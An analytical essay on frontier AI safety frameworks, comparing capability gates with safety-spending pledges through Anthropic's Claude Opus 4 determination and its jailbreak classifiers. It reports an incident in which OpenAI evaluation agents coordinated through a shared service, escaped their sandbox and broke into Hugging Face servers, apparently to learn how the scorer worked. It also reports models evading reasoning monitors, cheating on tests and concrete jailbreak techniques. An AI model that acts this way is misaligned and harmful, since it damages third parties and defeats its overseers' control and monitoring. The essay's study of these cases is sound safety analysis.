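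Anthropic may deploy a model that is "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or one that has crossed a threshold and has the required safeguards. In the second case, the company must also test whether the model is close to the next threshold, because ASL-3 protections would not be enough for that threshold.

If the required safeguards are not ready in time, the policy allows interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or handing some subjects to a weaker model. If Anthropic cannot put such measures in place, it must withdraw the model, or delete the weights if it cannot secure them. It also may not train a comparable or stronger model until it meets the security standard. Failing to meet the deployment standard does not restrict training, so a company with good security but poor misuse filters could keep training such models. Anthropic expected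 to need the harsher restrictions rarely because it could use interim measures.

OpenAI's framework requires the company to have safeguards against misuse in place before it deploys a model with High capability. A model with Critical capability requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Such a model could do damage even without being released, if an employee abused it or if its aims diverged from its developer's and it acted on them. When OpenAI published the framework, it had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical capability. Until it did, OpenAI was to halt further development if a model reached that level.

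Google DeepMind (2025) describes a more gradual process. The company applies some mitigations during normal development, before a model reaches a critical level, and its risk assessments end in an explicit decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published terms, an internal body must approve a written safety case before broad deployment.

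Other developers have copied parts of the procedure. METR, the non-profit that first proposed such policies, counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025 in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

METR lists nine frameworks with capability thresholds and nine with a condition for halting deployment. Eight frameworks are on both lists, so they had both parts of a deployment gate. Magic, which builds coding models, had thresholds but no such condition, while the South Korean internet company Naver had the condition but no thresholds. Six of the eight also provided for halting development: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. All twelve frameworks promised deployment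 safeguards of some kind. The count records only whether each element is present, so a vague threshold scores the same as a precise one.

### The determination on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It put Opus 4 under ASL-3, its first deployment at that level, and kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical report published with the models, sets out the evidence in unusual detail.

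The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had stayed below the threshold but had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after that launch, Anthropic decided to build the stronger protections for its next, most advanced model even if it had not established that the model needed them. The company wanted them ready before they became compulsory, and it expected to need practice. Because the safeguards were ready when the determination came, the case is a poor test of whether Anthropic would have delayed a launch.

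A team of specialists tested many versions of both models from different stages of training, including some without safety training. They combined the best scores from any version into one capability report, and a separate internal team criticised the report. Anthropic concentrated on biological weapons, which it considered the most serious danger in the category. It ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by British and American government institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration did the nuclear and radiological testing, and Anthropic does not publish those results.

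Most of the evaluations were "rule-out" tests, designed to show that a model is below the threshold if it fails them. "Rule-in" tests are much harder and are meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. The table gives the main results for the ASL-3 threshold.

| Test | Line set in advance | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial in which novices planned how to acquire a weapon | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score: acceptable; 5 times or more: significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
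| Long virology task 1 | Below 50%: ruled out; above 80%: ruled in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 50%: ruled out; above 80%: ruled in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Average score of human experts, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions on biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing DNA fragments that evade suppliers' screening | A viable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
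| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Approaching it on three |

The planning trial came closest to measuring the threshold itself. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, but every plan contained critical failures.

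Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the line of 2.8, so read literally, the model passed. Anthropic judged the result too close to the line to rule out the capability. The arithmetic supports that caution, because the ratio would have exceeded 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, and Anthropic gives that average a margin of 13 percentage points either way. The upper line was of little use in this trial, since even perfect plans would have scored only four times the control group's average.

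Other evidence was mixed. On the long virology tasks, in which the model had five attempts to design the steps needed to obtain a pathogen, Opus 4 scored above the rule-in line on one and in the inconclusive zone on the other. Deloitte's experts spent three days questioning the models and reported a substantially higher risk from Opus 4 at certain stages, and several outside testers thought it was different in kind from any model they had tried. But it did no better than its predecessor on the weapons questions, though human grading made those scores unreliable, and Deloitte found it still made errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

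Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, which was enough to require ASL-3 under the policy's default. Anthropic called the step precautionary and reserved the right to remove the protections if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

The Sonnet 4 decision shows that the default still leaves room for judgement. Sonnet 4 also scored in the inconclusive zone on both long virology tasks, which called for further evaluation under the test's own rules. But Anthropic ruled the danger out based on the planning trial, which had used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4, and on Deloitte's finding that the model resembled its predecessor. No single score decided either case, since Opus 4 received the safeguards despite falling short of the clearest line, and Sonnet 4 did not receive them despite exceeding a rule-out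 line.

Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 was well below the next threshold, CBRN-4. On questions about the creative engineering of harmless organisms it scored 0.45, against 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7, a difference within the margin of error. On four of six computational biology tasks the models were clearly below the rule-out line, and an expert who explored weapon design with the model thought it unlikely to help specialists much. How well any of these tests track the real danger is disputed; Ho and Berg (2025) took up the question soon after the launch in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*

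### The safeguards that followed

The main new protection for deployment was "constitutional classifiers", separate language models that read users' messages and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material. To train them, Anthropic listed prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and legitimate uses that touched on the same knowledge as the prohibited ones, then generated artificial conversations of each type. The classifiers add a moderate amount of computing to every request and sometimes block harmless ones.

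Slower and more accurate monitors check conversations afterwards, and Anthropic pays outsiders who report jailbreaks. When someone finds one, the company can generate many variants of it and retrain a classifier on them, aiming to close the gap within days or weeks. Testing before the launch turned up a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had found remedies for them. In a separate test using simple harmful requests, which are much easier to block than a determined attacker's attempts, the new safeguards blocked every harmful answer on biology that Opus 4 had given without them.

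Anthropic added more than 100 new security controls. Any employee who needs access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and company devices run only approved software. A less common measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, a low enough limit would make copying them slow and conspicuous, even after an intruder had broken in. In May 2025 the limits were preliminary and not yet that low.

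Much remained outside these protections:

- At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also mentions chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.
- The deployment measures did not aim to stop people from extracting single, widely available facts such as a chemical formula. They also did not target jailbreaks that work only now and then, because an attacker would need the model's help through a long series of steps.
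- Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could obtain exemptions from some classifiers.
- The security standard left out attacks by states that target the company, as well as insiders with continuing access to the weights. Anthropic had widened the exclusion for insiders on 14 May, the month of the launch.

Customers could use Opus 4 under the ordinary ASL-2 rules for every other purpose, such as programming or general research. The gate restricted one kind of use and left the product on sale, so Anthropic gave up much less than it would have by holding the model back.

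### A list of measures or a standard of performance

The frameworks differ in whether they set a standard of performance for the safeguards or list the measures that the developer has to adopt.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its detailed requirements for ASL-3 with general standards that it described as "more outcome-focused", because it wanted freedom to change its methods as it learned. OpenAI combines general standards and detailed requirements in one document. Its safeguards against misuse must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it gives examples of suitable measures but says they are not a checklist. For security, however, once a model reaches High capability, OpenAI requires a long list of specific practices, including multi-factor authentication, encrypted data, staff on call around the clock and regular outside audits.

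The division fits Coglianese and Lazer's analysis, in which rules that prescribe means suit stable technology. Computer security has established standards, and OpenAI's list draws on several of them. But methods for preventing misuse of language models were still changing from one release to the next.

An auditor can check a list item by item, but a company may complete the list and still lose the weights to a thief who exploits a weakness it doesn't cover. A performance standard addresses the theft or misuse directly, but someone has to decide what counts as meeting it. Anthropic's standard requires tests showing that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to extract dangerous help consistently, but it doesn't specify how many hours of testing are needed or what the pass mark is. Anthropic reasoned that a sensible pass mark depends on other things, such as how quickly it can detect and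 fix a jailbreak.

Even Anthropic's more outcome-focused policy kept one requirement that resembles a spending pledge. Anthropic expected that ASL-3 security would need roughly 5% to 10% of all employees to work on security and related areas. When Opus 4 launched, the figure was 5.2%, and Anthropic counted the commitment as fulfilled.

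## Does the gate put precautions where the danger is?

Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and left Sonnet 4 under the ordinary rules. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer and had helped METR develop the idea of if-then commitments, sees this selectivity as one advantage of a gate. If a developer defines the capability threshold well and keeps its commitment, the gate reduces the risk from dangerous models without adding restrictions to models that lack the dangerous ability. Precautions become stricter only as models become more capable of harm, so people who disagree about when the danger will arrive can accept the same rule.

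Karnofsky applies the same reasoning to open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use. Because users can strip the safeguards from such a model, he sees a case for never openly releasing one that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A gate would restrict only the models with that capability. He thinks this approach could replace a polarised argument about whether open models are good or bad with a question that tests can help answer, though he doesn't claim that any particular rule's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

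### Two developers

Suppose that developer A spends $10 billion a year on research and development, and its best model crosses no threshold. Developer B spends $500 million, and its model crosses the biological threshold. Karnofsky describes the person such a model could help as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. He suggests a chance of success above 10% as one possible threshold.

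A 10% spending pledge pays for $1 billion of safety work at A and $50 million at B. A gate requires only evaluations at A but full safeguards at B. The table adds two invented costs, $5 million for a developer's evaluations and $100 million for adequate safeguards.

| Commitment | Safety spending at A | Safety spending at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% pledge | $1 billion | $50 million | $1.05 billion |
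| 20% pledge | $2 billion | $100 million | $2.1 billion |
| Capability gate | $5 million | $105 million | $110 million |

The 10% pledge produces more than nine times as much safety spending as the gate, but it covers only half the cost of safeguards for B, which has the only dangerous model. Doubling the pledge would give B enough, but A would then owe $2 billion. At either rate, B could spend the money on other safety research and release the model without the safeguards. Under the gate, B could not release the model until the safeguards were ready, even if it couldn't afford them.

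The example favours the gate because A spends more but has the less dangerous model, whereas in practice spending and danger tend to go together. If A's model had also crossed the threshold, A's $1 billion would have covered the safeguards ten times over. But cases like B's should become more common, since Karnofsky expects any given capability to become cheaper and easier to produce, which brings in more developers. A's $1 billion is still useful, because it could pay for research that takes years, and B could use the results if A published them.

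So the gate is better at putting known safeguards on the models that need them now. This assumes that the developer has listed the dangers that matter, and that those dangers depend on what a model can do once people have access to it.

### Dangers missing from the list

A gate covers only the dangers on its list, and a framework can drop dangers from that list. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's February 2026 policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and all references to cyber operations. The policy contains no explanation, but they suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these dangers unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The change for cyberattacks was smaller than it sounds, because they had never had a threshold.

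That July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The break-ins show that its models could already do some harm of a kind that its policy no longer mentioned. They fell well short of a catastrophe, though, so they don't prove that Anthropic was wrong to drop the category.

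Defenders of gates can reply that developers are free to add thresholds as they learn. The same version of Anthropic's policy added "high-stakes sabotage", the risk that a model with extensive access to sensitive systems interferes with the training or use of its successors. OpenAI's (2023) first Preparedness Framework, adopted that December, included a process for identifying unknown risks. Karnofsky adds that different dangers often call for the same protection. For example, strong security for a model's weights would also help against a misuse nobody has thought of yet.

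This reply works for dangers that somebody notices in time and can describe as an ability. Karnofsky concedes that gates don't work well for harms that build up through many small incidents, where it may be better to watch for problems and react. And as long as a framework is voluntary, a company can remove categories as well as add them.

A larger safety budget could help researchers find unlisted dangers, because they can pursue a worry before anyone has turned it into a test. But there is little evidence that pledged money goes to such work. OpenAI announced its 20% pledge to address a danger it had already named. There is also no sign that more money would have kept the missing categories in Anthropic's policy. Williams and Freund don't mention a lack of resources as a reason for the removal, which looks like a decision about what the policy should cover.

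### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Cyberattacks were on OpenAI's list, and in July 2026 its models carried one out during a test. The company was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. They included the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which was responsible for most of the attack. Each agent (a running copy of a model that uses software tools to work through a task) had to attack a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards included in customers' versions so that it could measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

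According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks left messages for one another in a shared service for installing software and exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to a later OpenAI technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

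OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, work on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to review more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident.

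OpenAI regards attempts to cheat by looking up solutions as a main cause. Wijk and colleagues think the attack itself was mostly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the hidden data, but in their written reasoning they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the break-in could not have improved their results. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway, while some others declined to take part.

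### Ability and inclination

A capability evaluation measures whether a model can break into a computer system when its task requires it. Nobody had told the agents to break into Hugging Face, so the attack also depended on inclination, meaning how readily a model does such things when its developer does not want it to. A model with such harmful inclinations is called "misaligned".

Ability still matters, because a model that cannot break into a server will not do much damage there, whatever its inclinations. A gate based on ability therefore gives some protection against misaligned models too. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires safeguards against misalignment when the company heavily uses a model with High cybersecurity capability for its own research. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers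 this requirement.

This trigger was already disputed before the attack. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, reports that in February outside experts accused OpenAI of omitting these safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach High in cybersecurity. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked for days. But cybersecurity skill and long independent work are both abilities, and neither condition would have required evidence of how a model tends to behave.

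A model's inclinations can change a great deal while its abilities stay the same. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during the same cybersecurity evaluation. Adding the standing instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT could cut that rate more than a hundredfold.

A more capable model can also be better behaved. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity, a level above GPT-5.6 Sol's. But in OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also found in the same assessment that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to. Greater capability may therefore also make evidence about a model's inclinations less reliable.

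Such evidence has to come from watching what models do when they have a chance to misbehave. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported that every model it tested had tried to cheat on at least some tests. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. The Decoder reports that the investigations would try to establish what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment conditions had produced them.

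More money might well help here, because a safety budget can pay for research into making capable models reliably well behaved, which nobody yet knows how to do. After the attack, OpenAI put more computing power into understanding how its systems reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has not shown how much any given sum reduces misconduct.

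OpenAI also already had some of the relevant evidence. When it re-examined a training run that had contributed to the internal model, it found that unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had both become more frequent as training went on. However, it found this with its latest monitoring methods, which it had improved with hindsight. Better research beforehand might have revealed the trend in time.

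### Harm before deployment

A gate on deployment could not have stopped the attack, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that led it. The test also used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, but without the safeguards it was released with. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, it already had adequate safeguards but used them only on the models it served to customers.

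OpenAI's gate on development would have applied if the models had Critical capability, and several outside experts told Nolan the models seemed to have reached that level. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said a plain reading of the threshold supported this but the wording left room for doubt. The threshold refers to working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and these flaws might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about it.

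Even a perfectly clear threshold would have triggered safeguards too late to protect the evaluation itself, because a developer has to run the evaluation before it knows the result. The developer also learns most about a model's ability by testing it with the safeguards removed.

A developer can get around this by using a result it already has. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This is still a capability gate, but its trigger is a comparison with a known model, and the obligation begins during training. OpenAI extended the monitoring to all of Astra's tool use once it suspected that the model had Critical capability, weeks before release.

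OpenAI has since moved its checks even earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. It also recommended training frontier models without live internet access. A gate can therefore cover harm that occurs before deployment if the developer puts it early enough. But with an earlier gate, the developer has to rely more on predicting what a half-trained model can do.

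Whether a larger safety budget would have prevented the attack depends on why nobody was watching the agents. OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It ran this software on many frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI's explanations suggest that it misjudged where to look. The company says it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. According to The Next Web, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it had underestimated what the model could do.

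Staff also had warnings they could have acted on without a bigger budget. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity evaluation and its message board, and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later.

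Monitoring would probably have given people a better chance to intervene. OpenAI said in August that the monitoring system it was using by then would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An upgraded version, tested on a simulation of the incident, could have raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Both are the company's own reconstructions, using monitors it had improved after the incident. A real incident in September is better evidence. A model again reached the internet from a closed environment, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began to review it three minutes later.

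Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, so extra money for containment has limits. The case for extra money is stronger for monitoring, which uses a lot of computing power. A company that had set aside more computing power for safety might have monitored every evaluation by default instead of choosing which ones to monitor. But OpenAI has not said that it left these evaluations unmonitored because of cost, and nothing in its account suggests that its safety teams asked for the computing power to monitor them and were refused.

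## How the gate changes the return on safety work

A gate may also affect how much a developer wants to spend on safety, because it makes revenue depend on finishing the safeguards. When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it wrote that the policy "directly incentivizes us to solve the necessary safety issues", since solving them would let it keep training more powerful models. Anthropic also hoped for a "race to the top", in which other leading developers would adopt the same standard and compete to solve safety problems.

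In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* that autumn, Anthropic's chief executive advised developers to build the policy's requirements into their research and product plans, so that everyone would expect a missed safety deadline to delay training and launches. He said Anthropic's teams for security, misuse, adversarial testing and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) had needed to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of finishing the next level of safeguards in time. If so, the policy increased safety spending without setting a safety budget, though Amodei was promoting the policy to governments and gave no figures.

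### What a week of delay is worth

Suppose a finished model has crossed a capability threshold and would earn $100 million a week. The safeguards would take 20 weeks at the normal pace. Each extra $10 million spent on them would save a week, but no amount of money could get the work done in less than four weeks.

Under a gate, the developer pays $10 million for each week sooner it launches and earns $100 million in revenue from that week. If it cares only about profit, it keeps paying until it reaches the four-week floor. It then spends $160 million, launches 16 weeks sooner and gains $1.6 billion.

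Now suppose the developer has pledged to spend $50 million on safety and has no gate. It can launch at once, spend the $50 million and do no more safety work. Spending another dollar on safety would not make the launch any earlier, so it would earn the developer nothing.

| Situation | Safety spending | Delay | Revenue lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, normal pace | No extra | 20 weeks | $2 billion | $2 billion |
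| Gate, half the possible speed-up | $80 million extra | 12 weeks | $1.2 billion | $1.28 billion |
| Gate, full speed-up | $160 million extra | 4 weeks | $400 million | $560 million |
| $50 million pledge, no gate | $50 million | None | None | $50 million |

Safety work has some return even without a gate, because some customers will pay more for a safer product and a developer may want to avoid lawsuits. Those incentives also exist with a gate.

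The gate gives an even larger reward for planning. A developer that starts on the safeguards 20 weeks before the model is finished pays for neither a delay nor a rush, and so saves the whole $560 million. Anthropic prepared early in this way for Claude Opus 4.

The incentive depends on how much the model earns. If the model earned $10 million a week, a developer that spent $10 million to launch a week sooner would only break even, and if it earned less, the developer would do better to wait. The incentive also depends on whether the developer has a cheaper way to comply. Suppose the gate let it launch at once if it blocked every biology question, and that doing so lost it 2% of its revenue, or $2 million a week. It would then have no commercial reason to spend $10 million to get a more precise filter a week sooner. The public would be just as safe, but biologists would wait longer for a useful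 product.

### When competitors have gates too

Suppose two developers finish similar models in the same week and both have gates. The one that pays for the full speed-up launches after four weeks and has the market to itself for the next 16. It earns revenue sooner and may also win customers from its rival, so safety work is worth more than in the first example. This is roughly the race to the top that Anthropic hoped for.

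If the rival has no gate, it launches immediately. The developer with the gate still gains by hurrying, but only by limiting its losses, and some customers who leave during the four weeks may never come back. Competition therefore strengthens both the incentive to finish the safeguards and the incentive not to adopt a gate.

Amodei has described a different way for good practices to spread. Anthropic has recruited many people who liked one of its responsible practices, and he asks them to tell the employers they turned down that this was the reason. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this account in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies.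 His main objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build the most capable systems, which encourages rivals to race too. He thinks that even the best current safety practices fall far short of what is needed, and that spreading them therefore does not make up for encouraging the race.

### When nobody can build the safeguards in time

The incentive reverses if developers cannot build the safeguards soon. Suppose adequate protection will take 200 weeks to build, nearly four years, however much they spend. Complying with the gate then costs $20 billion in lost revenue. Extra safety work does not bring the launch forward, so it earns no more than it did under the spending pledge. Only a finding that the model has not crossed the threshold would allow an earlier launch.

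The developer makes that finding itself. If it cares only about profit, it will report honestly only when

chance of being caught × loss if caught > cost of complying

If a company has a one-in-four chance of being caught, the loss from being caught has to exceed $2.24 billion to deter it from ignoring a gate that costs $560 million, and $80 billion if the gate costs $20 billion. A company that breaks its own voluntary policy may lose customers, staff and its reputation, but those losses seem unlikely to reach $80 billion.

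The chance of being caught may also be low, because a developer can misreport without giving a false number. It can choose an easier test, stop looking for better ways to draw out the model's abilities, or accept the more convenient reading of an ambiguous result. An outsider would struggle to tell any of these from an honest mistake.

In principle, a developer facing a $20 billion cost from the gate could save that much by finding a way to build the safeguards sooner. But it will fund that research only if it expects to keep the gate for the next four years. If it expects to drop the gate when the time comes, it has no savings to expect from the research.

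Most people who run AI companies presumably care about more than profit, and a developer that caused a catastrophe would suffer from it too. The example shows only the direction and rough size of the commercial pressure. Under the same gate, that pressure pushes the same developer towards safety work when the safeguards are achievable and towards getting a favourable test result when they are not.

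### The account from inside Anthropic

Karnofsky has described both effects from experience. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, pushed for about a year to change it, and led its February 2026 rewrite. When the new version came out, he published a personal account of what the old one had done well and badly.

His clearest example of success is the defence against jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so robust without something much like the policy. Researchers prioritized the constitutional classifiers largely because of the pressure the policy created.

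He attributes much of the benefit to coordination. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep both running smoothly and cheaply. Other staff had to handle complaints about blocked requests, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and make sure partners selling Claude on other platforms ran the same protections. These people reported to different managers, had other priorities, and disagreed about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal that the company's leaders had publicly endorsed, and an officer whose job was to pursue it.

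This mechanism differs from the one in the example, where a single decision-maker compares revenue with spending. Karnofsky thinks the policy had most of its effect because everyone knew that the goal was public and had the leadership's support, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. As far as he could tell, the policy did not make people sacrifice everything else to meet the goal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* similarly says that the company had originally hoped for an "internal forcing function" that would make safeguards a requirement for launches and show a growing workforce how much they mattered.

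Anthropic's written explanation of its safeguards for its board and the public had a similar effect. When employees discussed loosening a protection, someone often pointed out that the company would have to justify the change in the next update. A spending pledge would not have prompted that reminder, because loosening a filter does not change the budget.

Karnofsky helped invent this kind of policy, so he has a reason to credit it with successes. He was also defending a rewrite, which gives him a reason to find faults in the version it replaced. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy, and Karnofsky says he is quite uncertain whether the jailbreak defences were worth all the attention they received.

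Sharma, Tong and colleagues, who built the classifiers, do support him on one point. They state in a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that they did the work as part of the policy's commitments.

### The falling cost of the classifiers

If a gate makes a safeguard compulsory, the developer also has a reason to reduce its drawbacks. Classifiers, for example, use computing power and cause mistaken refusals for as long as the model is on sale. Without a gate, the simplest way to avoid both is to switch the classifiers off.

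Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype that withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks but refused too many requests. They then made a more practical version, which blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for the model alone. Running the model with this version took 23.7% more computation, and the share of ordinary requests refused rose by 0.38 percentage points.

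A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that those drawbacks had limited the first version's practical use. They had also found two kinds of attack that worked against it. In one, attackers scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a long computer program and asked the model to reassemble the question. In the other, they had the model use code words in its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that a classifier checking only the answer did not flag it.

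The researchers designed the new system to fix both problems. One classifier now reads each answer together with the question, which exposes many of the coded replies. This change alone increased the computation required by half, so the researchers added a lighter first stage to decide which conversations needed a closer look. In the final version, the first stage is a "linear probe", a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no computation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second-stage classifier.

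Cunningham and colleagues compared the final system with two intermediate designs and a rebuilt version of the older one.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
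| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In a summary for general readers, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the added compute fell from 23.7% to about 1%, and that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The table supports the first claim, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%.

The fall in refusals is less certain. The 0.38% came from a different classifier, tested on earlier traffic. The rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The final system refused about a third less than that, but both intermediate designs refused even less. The rates in the last column also partly reflect the researchers' choice of sensitivity, because they tuned the older and intermediate designs to refuse about 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

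The evidence on security is also thinner than the table suggests. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts against the final system. At the older design's rate they would have found about four, and a second jailbreak would have made the final system look worse than both intermediate ones. Still, the classifiers now need much less compute, without any sign that they have become weaker.

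The safeguard remains burdensome even with cheaper classifiers, because they reduced the developer's computing costs more than they reduced refusals, which fall mainly on users. An average over all traffic also hides who receives the refusals. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so biologists and chemists probably encounter refusals far more often than one request in 2,000. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz includes "crazy aggressive bio filtering" in his summary of the decisions that Amodei cites in the company's defence, and agrees that these decisions came at a substantial cost to Anthropic.

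This is what one would expect if a gate rewards cheaper safeguards, but it doesn't prove that the gate was responsible. Companies try to reduce the cost of anything they run at scale, and Anthropic might have kept the classifiers for other reasons. The policy's more distinctive effect was probably to rule out the cheapest option, using no classifiers.

A spending pledge would create a different incentive. Suppose a developer spends $20 million a week on running its model. Reducing the classifiers' overhead from 23.7% to 1% saves it about $235 million a year. The developer keeps that money under a gate, but under a pledge that counts the classifiers as safety spending, it has to spend the same amount on other safety work to meet its target. That could be good for long-term research, but it leaves the developer with no financial reason to look for the saving.

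### Security and the next level

Karnofsky thinks the policy had a mixed effect on computer security. It pushed Anthropic to build up its security staff, which he thinks was good, and to concentrate on protecting its models' weights from theft. Much of the effort went into limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems. He still considers that a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

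Employees also disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought Anthropic had to protect the weights even from technically skilled colleagues with authorised access to them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met without the new limits on data.

At the next level, the problem resembled the 200-week example. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against theft by state-backed programmes once models reached the higher capability thresholds, and Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The urgency that had produced the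 jailbreak defences disappeared. The options seemed to be long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or gradual improvements made in the hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

He also describes "distortive pressures" on the company's risk assessment. Everyone knew that declaring a model above one of the higher thresholds could badly damage the company, and he thought it would bring little public benefit. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

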